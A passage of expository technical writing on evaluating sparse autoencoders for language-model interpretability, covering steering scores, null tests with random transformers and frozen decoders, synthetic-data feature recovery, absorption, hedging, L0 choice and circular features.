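The test allows a fact to be spread across many latents. Hoang and colleagues used a standard method that trains a mask to select which latents to copy. For the country of a city, the mask included 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 latents in the ReLU dictionary and 2,828 in the TopK dictionary. Many of these may be unnecessary, since 40% of the ReLU latents had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts. A good RAVEL score is evidence for the selected set as a whole, and each latent in it needs its own test.

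### Interpretability and steering

A latent with a good explanation isn't necessarily useful for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each one two scores. One was the accuracy of its explanations in a detection test. The other was its steering score in AxBench, averaged over 100 labelled latents. To steer, they added the latent's decoder direction d to the activation vector x:

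x′ = x + αm·d

Here m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its maximum activation, and α is the steering strength. They chose α on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

The two scores agreed only weakly. Kendall's rank correlation between them was 0.30, which means they ranked about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues then kept only latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This at least doubled the average steering score in all three models. In Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 0.133 to 0.328. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering and interpretability scores fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

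The comparison is between whole dictionaries, so it can't show whether the best-explained latents within a dictionary steer better than the others. Paulo and colleagues looked at single latents in Gemma 2 9B and found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and how well an explanation described the latent's effect. One latent makes the model write words about reputation. It is active wherever the next word is likely to be about reputation, and such places can have little else in common, so the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5.

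Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. Their output score uses the logit lens to find a feature's typical tokens, then measures how much more likely these become when the feature is amplified. When Wang and colleagues selected features by this score, the average steering score in Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.133 to 0.233.

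Some latents both detect a concept and steer the model's output, as most of those that Jørgensen and Hansen selected did. But a high detection score doesn't show whether a latent will steer well, so researchers need to test its effect on the output separately.

### Large pushes and control directions

Steering strongly enough makes almost any direction look meaningful. Suppose an activation vector has a length of 10, and a researcher adds 100 along a perpendicular direction d. The result has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with d. Normalisation then shrinks the original content to about a tenth of its former size, so the next block receives nearly the same vector whatever the text was. The model may then write the same few words after every prompt, and a judge can easily name what the outputs have in common. This shows how the later layers respond to an extreme input, but the direction may not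 have this effect in ordinary text.

Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength. They define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention. They then measure how much more probable an explanation becomes to another language model after it reads the steered text:

score = average of [log p(explanation | steered text) − log p(explanation | ordinary text)]

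A model can be far more sensitive along one direction than another, as Phi-2 was in Tuomi's experiment, so adding vectors of equal length isn't a sufficient control.

The right control depends on what else could explain the effect:

- A random direction, adjusted to change the predictions by the same amount, shows whether any disturbance would have the effect.
- Other latents with similar frequency and strength, like those that Hoang and colleagues removed, show whether any active latent would do.
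- An explanation taken from another latent shows whether the judge would accept almost any label. In the AxBench test by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, texts written for the wrong concept never led the judge to the target concept.
- A direction for the closest rival explanation tests the label itself. For a direction labelled "the model suspects a test", the rival might be a direction for artificial-looking prompts.

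A random direction is the easiest control to add, but it is also the weakest. A direction for artificial-looking prompts might outperform it as clearly as a direction for suspecting a test, so only a comparison between those two directions could support the label "suspecting a test".

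## Comparing with random models and random dictionaries

A random direction is a control for a single feature. To test a whole dictionary, researchers can run a null test, which repeats the procedure with a language model or dictionary that has learned nothing and compares the scores. Suppose explanations of a dictionary's latents predict their activity with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If explanations of a random dictionary's latents reach only 55%, most of the improvement over guessing depends on training. If they reach 78%, the original 80% is little evidence that training found anything.

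A dictionary that fails a null test may still contain real features. If a high score is easy to get, a dictionary of real features and a dictionary of arbitrary directions can both score well. The failure is then evidence that the score is a poor way to tell them apart.

### Randomising the model or the dictionary

One null test is to train a dictionary as usual, but on activation vectors from a random language model. These vectors still depend on the text but contain nothing that the language model learned. If the dictionary scores well, the text and the architecture alone can produce that score.

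The other null test keeps the trained language model but uses a random dictionary. The model's features are all present in the activation vectors, but the dictionary's directions are arbitrary. If this dictionary scores well, a dictionary doesn't need the right directions to get a high score. The result isn't evidence about whether the model has features.

### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

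Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the first kind of test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a noise control:

- The first random version had Pythia's own starting weights, from before any training.
- The second had new random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. This matters because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement.
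- The third had new random weights everywhere except in the embeddings and the final matrix, which kept their trained values.
- The noise control was the trained model with random input. Each token got a fresh random vector every time it occurred, in place of its embedding.

They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active per token. They then drew 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

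In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The trained and random models were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. Random versions of smaller models such as Pythia-70M had relatively low fuzzing scores, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed in larger models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

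Fuzzing scores on Pythia-1B were also similar for full-size SAEs and very small SAEs with only four active latents per token, even though the very small SAEs explained clearly less variance.

Some measures can't be used to compare random models with trained ones. A random model predicts very badly with or without an SAE, so loss recovered is meaningless for it. Shi and colleagues repeat a similar warning from the SAEBench researchers about a score that is relative to the model's own probe accuracy. Probe accuracy starts much lower for a random model, so its score isn't comparable with a trained model's.

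A simple measure of variety did better. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the examples that activated it most and computed the share p of the total activation that fell on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, entropy tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

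The useful sign of quality was high entropy combined with a high fuzzing score. In Pythia-6.9B, some of the trained model's latents had both, meaning that each was active on many different tokens that one explanation still covered. In the random versions, scores fell as entropy rose. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the noise control had the highest entropy.

### How structure in the text survives random weights

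One latent from Pythia-6.9B with entirely random weights illustrates where the high scores come from. Its top examples mentioned the Starkville symphony orchestra, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, and "Stark" was the only active token in all three. But the explainer described the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

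A random model can produce such a latent because even a random embedding gives a token the same vector every time. The blocks above add other vectors to it but don't systematically remove it. The activation vectors at "Stark" are therefore similar across texts, and an SAE can learn a latent for them. In the noise control, a token doesn't get the same vector every time, which would explain why the latents had no good explanations even though the blocks were fully trained.

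Heap and colleagues make the point more generally with a short calculation. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of feature directions, x = Dz, with the directions in the columns of D and the coefficients in z. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The coefficients haven't changed, so the output is as sparse as before, with new directions WD. A random matrix preserves this structure, and an SAE trained on the output can find it.

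Real transformer blocks are nonlinear, and a random nonlinear network may create some sparsity itself. When the researchers passed Gaussian vectors, which have no sparse features, through a small random network, SAEs could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as when the input data did have sparse features. The researchers leave open whether sparsity in random transformers comes more from the input data or from the network.

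A random transformer carries information about the current token, and Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may describe this information faithfully. The "Stark" latent is therefore not an error, but it would be a mistake to treat it as something the model learned. For the same reason, a well-explained latent for a single word in a trained model, like many of those that Riggs found, is weak evidence of learning. Latents such as the one for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet are harder to explain this way, because no single token accounts for them.

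### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the second kind of test. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the same activations:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent always adds the random direction it started with. Only the encoder and the biases or thresholds learn.
- With a softly frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move but has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder learns freely.
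- With a frozen encoder, the directions that detect features stay random, and the decoder learns.

They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The table gives results from the November 2026 version of the paper for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The causal editing score is from RAVEL, the fact-editing benchmark.

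| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o mini explained 200 randomly chosen latents and predicted which of 100 texts activated each one. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.87 according to the abstract, and the softly frozen decoder scored 0.88 according to the body of the paper. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, and one of them seemed to respond to the names of sports teams.

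Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieves all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at causal editing. The editing score comes from the softly frozen decoder, which is worse at probing but has the best reconstruction of the three baselines (0.79 against 0.85 for fully trained SAEs).

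The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 also used some information about the real activations. Its directions came from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activation vectors, so they tended to lie along the directions in which those vectors vary most. With directions drawn uniformly from the whole space, single-latent probing accuracy was 0.67.

Small gaps in single-latent probing are also hard to interpret. Chanin reran SAEBench's tests five times on one unchanged SAE and estimated that two scores from single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a gap of 0.03 is still close to it. With five latents per probe, the noise was about a third as large, and the trained SAE beat the best baseline by 0.05.

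Each measure was used in 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one, across both Gemma layers, the Llama layer and two SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for single-latent probing and in 20 for causal editing. With only three runs per dictionary, the other comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. Training therefore improves these scores in most cases, but often by less than the trained SAEs' scores alone would suggest.

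The causal editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a poor result. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, every dictionary, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the test could hardly separate good dictionaries from bad ones there.

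### How much a softly frozen decoder can learn

The softly frozen decoder is the only baseline that matches trained SAEs at causal editing, so much depends on how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is essentially zero, about 10⁻³¹⁶. Their dictionary therefore can't contain the feature's exact direction. It can come a good part of the way, however. A decoder direction d that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can have the form

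d = 0.8r + 0.6f

where f is any unit vector perpendicular to r. If f is a feature of the model, d has a cosine of 0.6 with it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of about 74,000 random directions would typically reach only 0.09.

The constraint is even weaker for a group of latents. Suppose 100 latents have the same learned part f but different random starts, and an intervention raises all of their coefficients by 1. The learned parts add up to a length of 60, while the random parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 8. The combined change has a cosine of 0.99 with the feature, although each latent's direction is mostly random. RAVEL allows this because its edits can use thousands of latents at once.

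Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the constraint. The next table shows those results alongside the results for the frozen decoder whose directions were drawn evenly from the whole space, because the softly frozen decoders started the same way. The second column follows from the formula above.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Possible cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
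|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

They emphasise that probing and causal editing scores hardly change as the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and conclude that these measures can't show that a dictionary has learned meaningful directions. The last row supports a different reading for causal editing. Moving from a limit of 0.95 to a completely frozen decoder lowers the score by 0.12, three times the drop from no limit to 0.95. The small part of each direction that can still learn therefore seems to account for most of the gain from training the decoder. On probing, however, the frozen decoder does slightly better than the softly frozen ones.

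They also observed that after 5% of ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They call this lazy training and take it as a sign that SAEs get good scores without discovering features. A softly frozen decoder therefore resembles an ordinary SAE early in training more than it resembles a random dictionary. Its success shows that the exact decoder directions matter less to these scores than researchers had assumed, but it is weaker evidence that training contributes nothing.

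### What the trained encoder contributes

In the two baselines that restrict the decoder, the encoder still learns from the model's activations. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A latent that reliably detects German text can add a random direction to the reconstruction without lowering either score.

Chanin confirmed this with a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by shuffling the decoder directions among the latents, so that each latent kept its activations but added another latent's direction. The interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the accuracy of probes on five latents stayed at 0.86, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. So we can't use a frozen decoder's good results on probing or interpretability to judge whether trained decoder directions are right.

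Korznikov and colleagues offer another explanation for the probing results: in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck. The frozen encoder tests this more directly than the frozen decoder because the directions it uses to detect concepts are random. Its single-latent accuracy of 0.64 is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, so luck or the general arrangement of the activation vectors accounts for part of the score. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar in BERT, where the sentences that scored highest along a random direction usually shared a pattern.

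Chanin also tried a dictionary with a random encoder and decoder, with the threshold set to match the L0 of the trained SAE. This is the cleanest null test of the dictionary, since only the threshold depended on real activations. The interpretability score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, probing with five latents from 0.86 to 0.74, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. All three measures therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from a fully random one. But someone who saw only the probing score of 0.74 might think the random dictionary was weak but meaningful.

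These results mainly cast doubt on the measures. A dictionary's high interpretability or probing score is poor evidence that its decoder directions belong to the model, and steering with a latent relies on those directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a contribution to evaluation standards, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and looking at the gaps on each measure separately. Some researchers have begun to include such baselines. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares its SAEs with one whose decoder is frozen at its random initial values.

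### Tests that random dictionaries fail

Some tests do separate trained dictionaries from restricted ones. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues tried to control the model's answer on indirect object identification, the task with Alice and Bob, by editing only a few latents. Dictionaries with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic above, because the random parts of the latents have little chance to cancel when an edit uses only a few.

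Training SAEs more than once can also show that a language model is random. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 can get high detection scores, but that training another SAE from a different random start doesn't produce the same features. This is a little surprising if the latents mostly stand for single tokens, since a second SAE should find those again.

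Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching latents from separately trained SAEs have similar effects on a model's output, using vision models rather than language models. Li removed a latent's contribution, then separately removed that of its closest match in a second SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs of trained latents passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

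The zero is less impressive than it looks, because two contributions can meet the same limit at the edited layer only if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.87, and random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close to a learned one. Li also ran a control designed to be harder to pass, training SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. Their decoders could learn, but only from data without sparse features. In the two settings where Li tried this, one of 5,120 pairs passed.

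## Tests on data whose true features are known

Random controls can show that a score is too easy to get, but not whether a dictionary contains the right directions, because nobody knows which directions a language model uses. Researchers therefore make artificial activation vectors from directions they have chosen, train an SAE on the vectors, and check whether it finds those directions.

*SynthSAEBench* argues that failure on artificial data is more informative than success. An SAE that can't find linear features in data made only of such features is unlikely to find them in a real model, but success on artificial data doesn't prove that SAEs work on language models.

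### Building the vectors and scoring recovery

Most of these tests follow the same steps.

1. Draw a set of random unit vectors d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. These are the true features.
2. For each artificial token, decide at random which features are active.
3. Draw a coefficient for each active feature and add up the results: x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ.
4. Train an SAE on the vectors x without giving it the features or the coefficients.

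The simplest score for a true feature is its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction. A moderate score can arise by chance. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to any given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.35. One latent can also count as the match for several features. A stricter score is the average cosine after pairing latents and features one to one so that their total similarity is as high as possible. Other scores compare the coefficients or measure whether a latent is active at the same tokens as its feature.

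### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues, who introduced the frozen baselines, also ran a test of this kind. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with 20 active per vector on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every vector leaves fewer other solutions for training to find.

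Reconstruction can be this good because 3,200 directions fill a 100-dimensional space quite densely. If the closest direction to a vector has a cosine of 0.35 with it, subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Twenty directions chosen one after another can remove most of the squared length, even if none is a true feature.

Korznikov and colleagues then made the feature frequencies more realistic, ranging from about one token in 16 to one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The most common tenth of the features accounts for about 63% of all activations here, so an SAE can reconstruct the vectors fairly well while missing the rest.

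Choi and colleagues got better results on the less crowded, 768-dimensional data they also used to measure the amortisation gap. They varied the number of features and how uneven their frequencies were. The table gives their results with equal frequencies and one-to-one matching.

| True features | ReLU: average cosine | ReLU: explained variance | TopK: average cosine | TopK: explained variance |
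|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

In the last row, TopK's directions are hardly better than random ones, whose best match would have a cosine of about 0.14, yet TopK still explains 40% of the variance. Recovery also fell as the frequencies became more uneven. Choi and colleagues' own method, which searches for each vector's coefficients during training, recovered nearly all the directions in all 16 settings, so the data contained enough information to find them.

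TopK succeeded with 32 equally frequent features per dimension in one of these two studies but failed with 12 per dimension in the other. Neither study explains the difference, which probably depends on details of training as well as the data.

### Which setting resembles a language model

Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their settings is closest to a real model. That depends on several properties of the data, some of which are easier to judge than others.

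Crowding probably makes Korznikov and colleagues' test harder than the real task. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, all with a coefficient of 1, interference on an inactive feature is typically 0.45. About 40 inactive features have projections above 1 by chance, twice the number of active features. In Choi and colleagues' smallest setting, the interference is about 0.28, and on average fewer than one inactive feature has a projection above 1.

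*SynthSAEBench* measures crowding as the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour, averaged over all features. The value is 0.15 for its own data and about 0.36 for Korznikov and colleagues' data. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would give a value of about 0.15. These comparisons assume that a model spreads its features about as evenly as random directions, which may be wrong for features with related meanings.

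The settings in which features occur with uneven frequency are the realistic ones. They also reproduce what Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a concept's frequency largely determined whether it had its own latent. The loss of rare features is therefore the result most likely to carry over to real models.

Both studies also oversimplify the data by making features occur independently of one another. *SynthSAEBench* arranges about two thirds of its 16,384 features in trees, where a feature can be active only if the one above it is, and adds correlations between features. It recommends SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that real dictionaries are always smaller than the number of features.

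Under these conditions, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although they reconstructed the vectors poorly. SAEs that choose their latents by matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors well but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers made the space more crowded, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between directions to improve their reconstructions.

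Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found a sign that independent features are a poor model of real text. In artificial data, wide SAEs activated nearly the same latents for two features together as for the two separately. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 270M phrases such as "yellow shovel", adding the adjective switched off some of the noun's latents. Under the pattern seen in artificial data, "shovel" would have kept its latents and gained some for yellow. The difference may come from the language model rather than the SAE, because the model itself may represent "shovel" differently when it follows "yellow".

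### Absorption

Features that depend on each other cause specific errors, and the best understood is absorption. Absorption affects a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only where the parent does. For example, the parent could be "starts with S" and the child could be "is the word 'short'".

Suppose the parent direction p (for words starting with S) and the child direction q (for the word "short") are perpendicular unit vectors, and both have a coefficient of 1 whenever the child is present. Two separate latents reconstruct p + q with coefficients of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. One merged latent, with the unit direction (p + q)/√2, reconstructs it equally well with a coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The dictionary still needs a parent latent for the other S-words, so the L1 penalty is lowest when the merged latent is active on "short" and the parent latent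 is active on every S-word except "short". The encoder can produce this pattern by taking the dot product of the input with p − q for the parent latent, which gives 1 for p alone and 0 for p + q.

Training can reach this arrangement gradually. If the child's latent takes over half of the parent's contribution, the two coefficients are 0.5 and 1.12, so the penalty has already fallen to 1.62.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result without fixing the length of the directions, in which case the penalty falls from 2 to 1. They also trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature was made a child of another, the parent's latent became inactive wherever the child was present. If the parent's strength varied, its latent sometimes stayed weakly active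 to correct the reconstruction. For example, its coefficient was 0.22 when both features were at 1.

"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. The study gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the activation vector at "dog". For each letter, it trained a linear probe and found the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The accuracy of these latents varied widely, and none of the SAEs detected first letters as well as the probes did.

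In one dictionary at layer 3, the latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent damaged the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers first took the S direction out of it, removing what was left had no significant effect, so the "short" latent was supplying the information that the word starts with S.

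*A is for Absorption* counts a case as absorption if the latents for a letter are inactive, a probe still detects the letter, and a single other latent that overlaps with the probe has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the letter's main latent is still weakly active. The method also doesn't work past layer 17, because by then the model has copied the information about the letter to a later token.

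As with Riggs's dollar-sign latent, reading the texts that activate the S latent can't reveal these gaps. They matter most when a latent is used to detect something like deceptive behaviour, because the cases it misses can seem arbitrary.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption requires enough latents to represent both features. When a dictionary has a latent for only one of them, that latent tends to mix in part of the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error.

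In one example, a parent feature p occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with its child q on 10%, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points along p, it doesn't reconstruct the child at all, and the average squared error is 0.10. If it points along 0.96p + 0.29q, it reconstructs the parent alone slightly worse but the two together much better, and the error falls to 0.07. The mixed direction is therefore better than the true one, and adding a sparsity penalty doesn't change this.

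Hedging can also occur between features that aren't parent and child. If two features tend to occur together and only one has a latent, that latent can mix in some of the missing feature, although a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this. If the features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature. When the features were independent, the latent in the experiment learned the right direction, but the SAE's bias included some of the missing feature.

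To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. The old latents should then lose any parts of features that now have their own latents. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the result for random directions. Absorption can't explain such changes, because it leaves the parent's decoder direction intact.

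Hedging was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 latents. When the researchers added a single latent, it came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

A larger dictionary reduces hedging and increases absorption. The same tradeoff applies within Matryoshka SAEs, because their early groups of latents act as small dictionaries. In the encoder, hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's latent and absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss and got better scores on sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and one other measure, though they don't expect one set of loss weights to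 suit every feature. Chanin later advised against using targeted probe perturbation.

### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents for every feature still mixes features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated vectors from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with different values of L0. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were still right. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

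The SAE mixed directions because doing so again lowered the reconstruction error. When only 5 latents could be active, its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. In a smaller example, training moved an SAE away from the true features it started with when L0 was set to 1.8 instead of 2.

This undermines the standard practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0 and preferring whichever reconstructs better. At a low L0, researchers using such a plot would reject a perfect dictionary. A low L0 early in training also does lasting damage. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved to 11 still learned the right features, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

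Mixed latents also make steering less precise. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together. Steering with this latent would also push the model's activations in the opposite direction to the Harry Potter feature, and that opposite direction may not represent anything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain the disappointing steering results for SAEs.

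In a real model the right L0 is unknown, but the decoder directions give evidence of mixing. They overlap more when many latents contain parts of the same features. In the artificial data, the average overlap between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including those in *Qwen-Scope* that allow 50 active latents.

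The correct L0 may not be 200. The overlap for Gemma 2 2B hardly changed over a wide range of L0, so this measure is better for ruling out very low values than for finding the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also think one L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. In the first-letter experiments, Gemma Scope latents were most accurate with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Huang and colleagues found that allowing more active latents made rare latents less stable when a text was reworded.

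### Circles and other curved features

Synthetic tests usually assume that each feature is one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes features that need at least two. It used SAEs to find planes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B where the days of the week lie in order around one circle and the months around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that involve counting forward in days or months.

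An SAE can represent such a circle in more than one way. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every day with at most two active at a time. A day 51 degrees from one of these directions needs coefficients of 0.62 and 0.78, for an L1 penalty of 1.41. Seven latents, one for each day, reduce the penalty to 1. A sparsity penalty therefore favours a separate latent for each day if the dictionary has room, and the label "Tuesday" doesn't show that the latent is part of a circle.

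*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial vectors that combined several known curved shapes. The vectors had 128 dimensions and the SAEs had 512 latents. When about four latents were active at a time, a small group of latents together covered each shape. When fewer were active, the shapes were split across unrelated latents. When more were active, many of the latents active at each point were redundant and no longer responded to anything specific.

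In real models, SAEs mixed these solutions, with some latents responding to one part of a shape and others overlapping. Steering with one such latent moves the activation vector off the curve instead of along it. In the artificial data, the shapes could still be recovered from which latents tend to be active together and which rarely are. A latent can therefore be a real part of the model's representation without being a complete feature.

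Separate latents may represent weekdays more accurately than the circle implies. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother when they steered at a late layer.

They also tested whether the gaps between days represent anything, such as times of day. Stating the time of day moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but steering along a time-of-day direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text, the vectors clustered around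 the seven days and left the gaps empty. The circular arrangement is real, but this model seems to treat the days as seven separate states. More continuous concepts, such as temperature, need a separate test.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that absorption, hedging and splitting occur even in the best possible solution, so they are not necessarily failures of training. The theory covers dictionaries with an L1 penalty and directions of length 1. It assumes the best coefficients for every vector, which rules out a weak encoder as the cause.

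One result limits which pairs of latents can coexist. Take latent 2's coefficient, subtract its average, and divide by the size of the lowest value this gives, so that the new minimum is −1. Now look only at the tokens where latent 1 is inactive. In an optimal dictionary,

−cos θ must lie within the range of these values,

where θ is the angle between the two decoder directions. If the latents are rare and independent, latent 2 is sometimes inactive and sometimes strongly active at these tokens. The range then runs from −1 to above 1, and any angle is allowed. But if latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador", latent 2 is always inactive when latent 1 is. The only value in the range is −1, so cos θ has to be 1 and the two directions have to be identical. No optimal dictionary can contain "dog" and "labrador" as separate latents that are active together.

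The conflict disappears if the latents never overlap. The dictionary can avoid overlap by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed (splitting) or by keeping a "dog" latent that is inactive on labradors (absorption). But two strongly correlated features can still have their own latents, as long as each sometimes occurs at full strength without the other.

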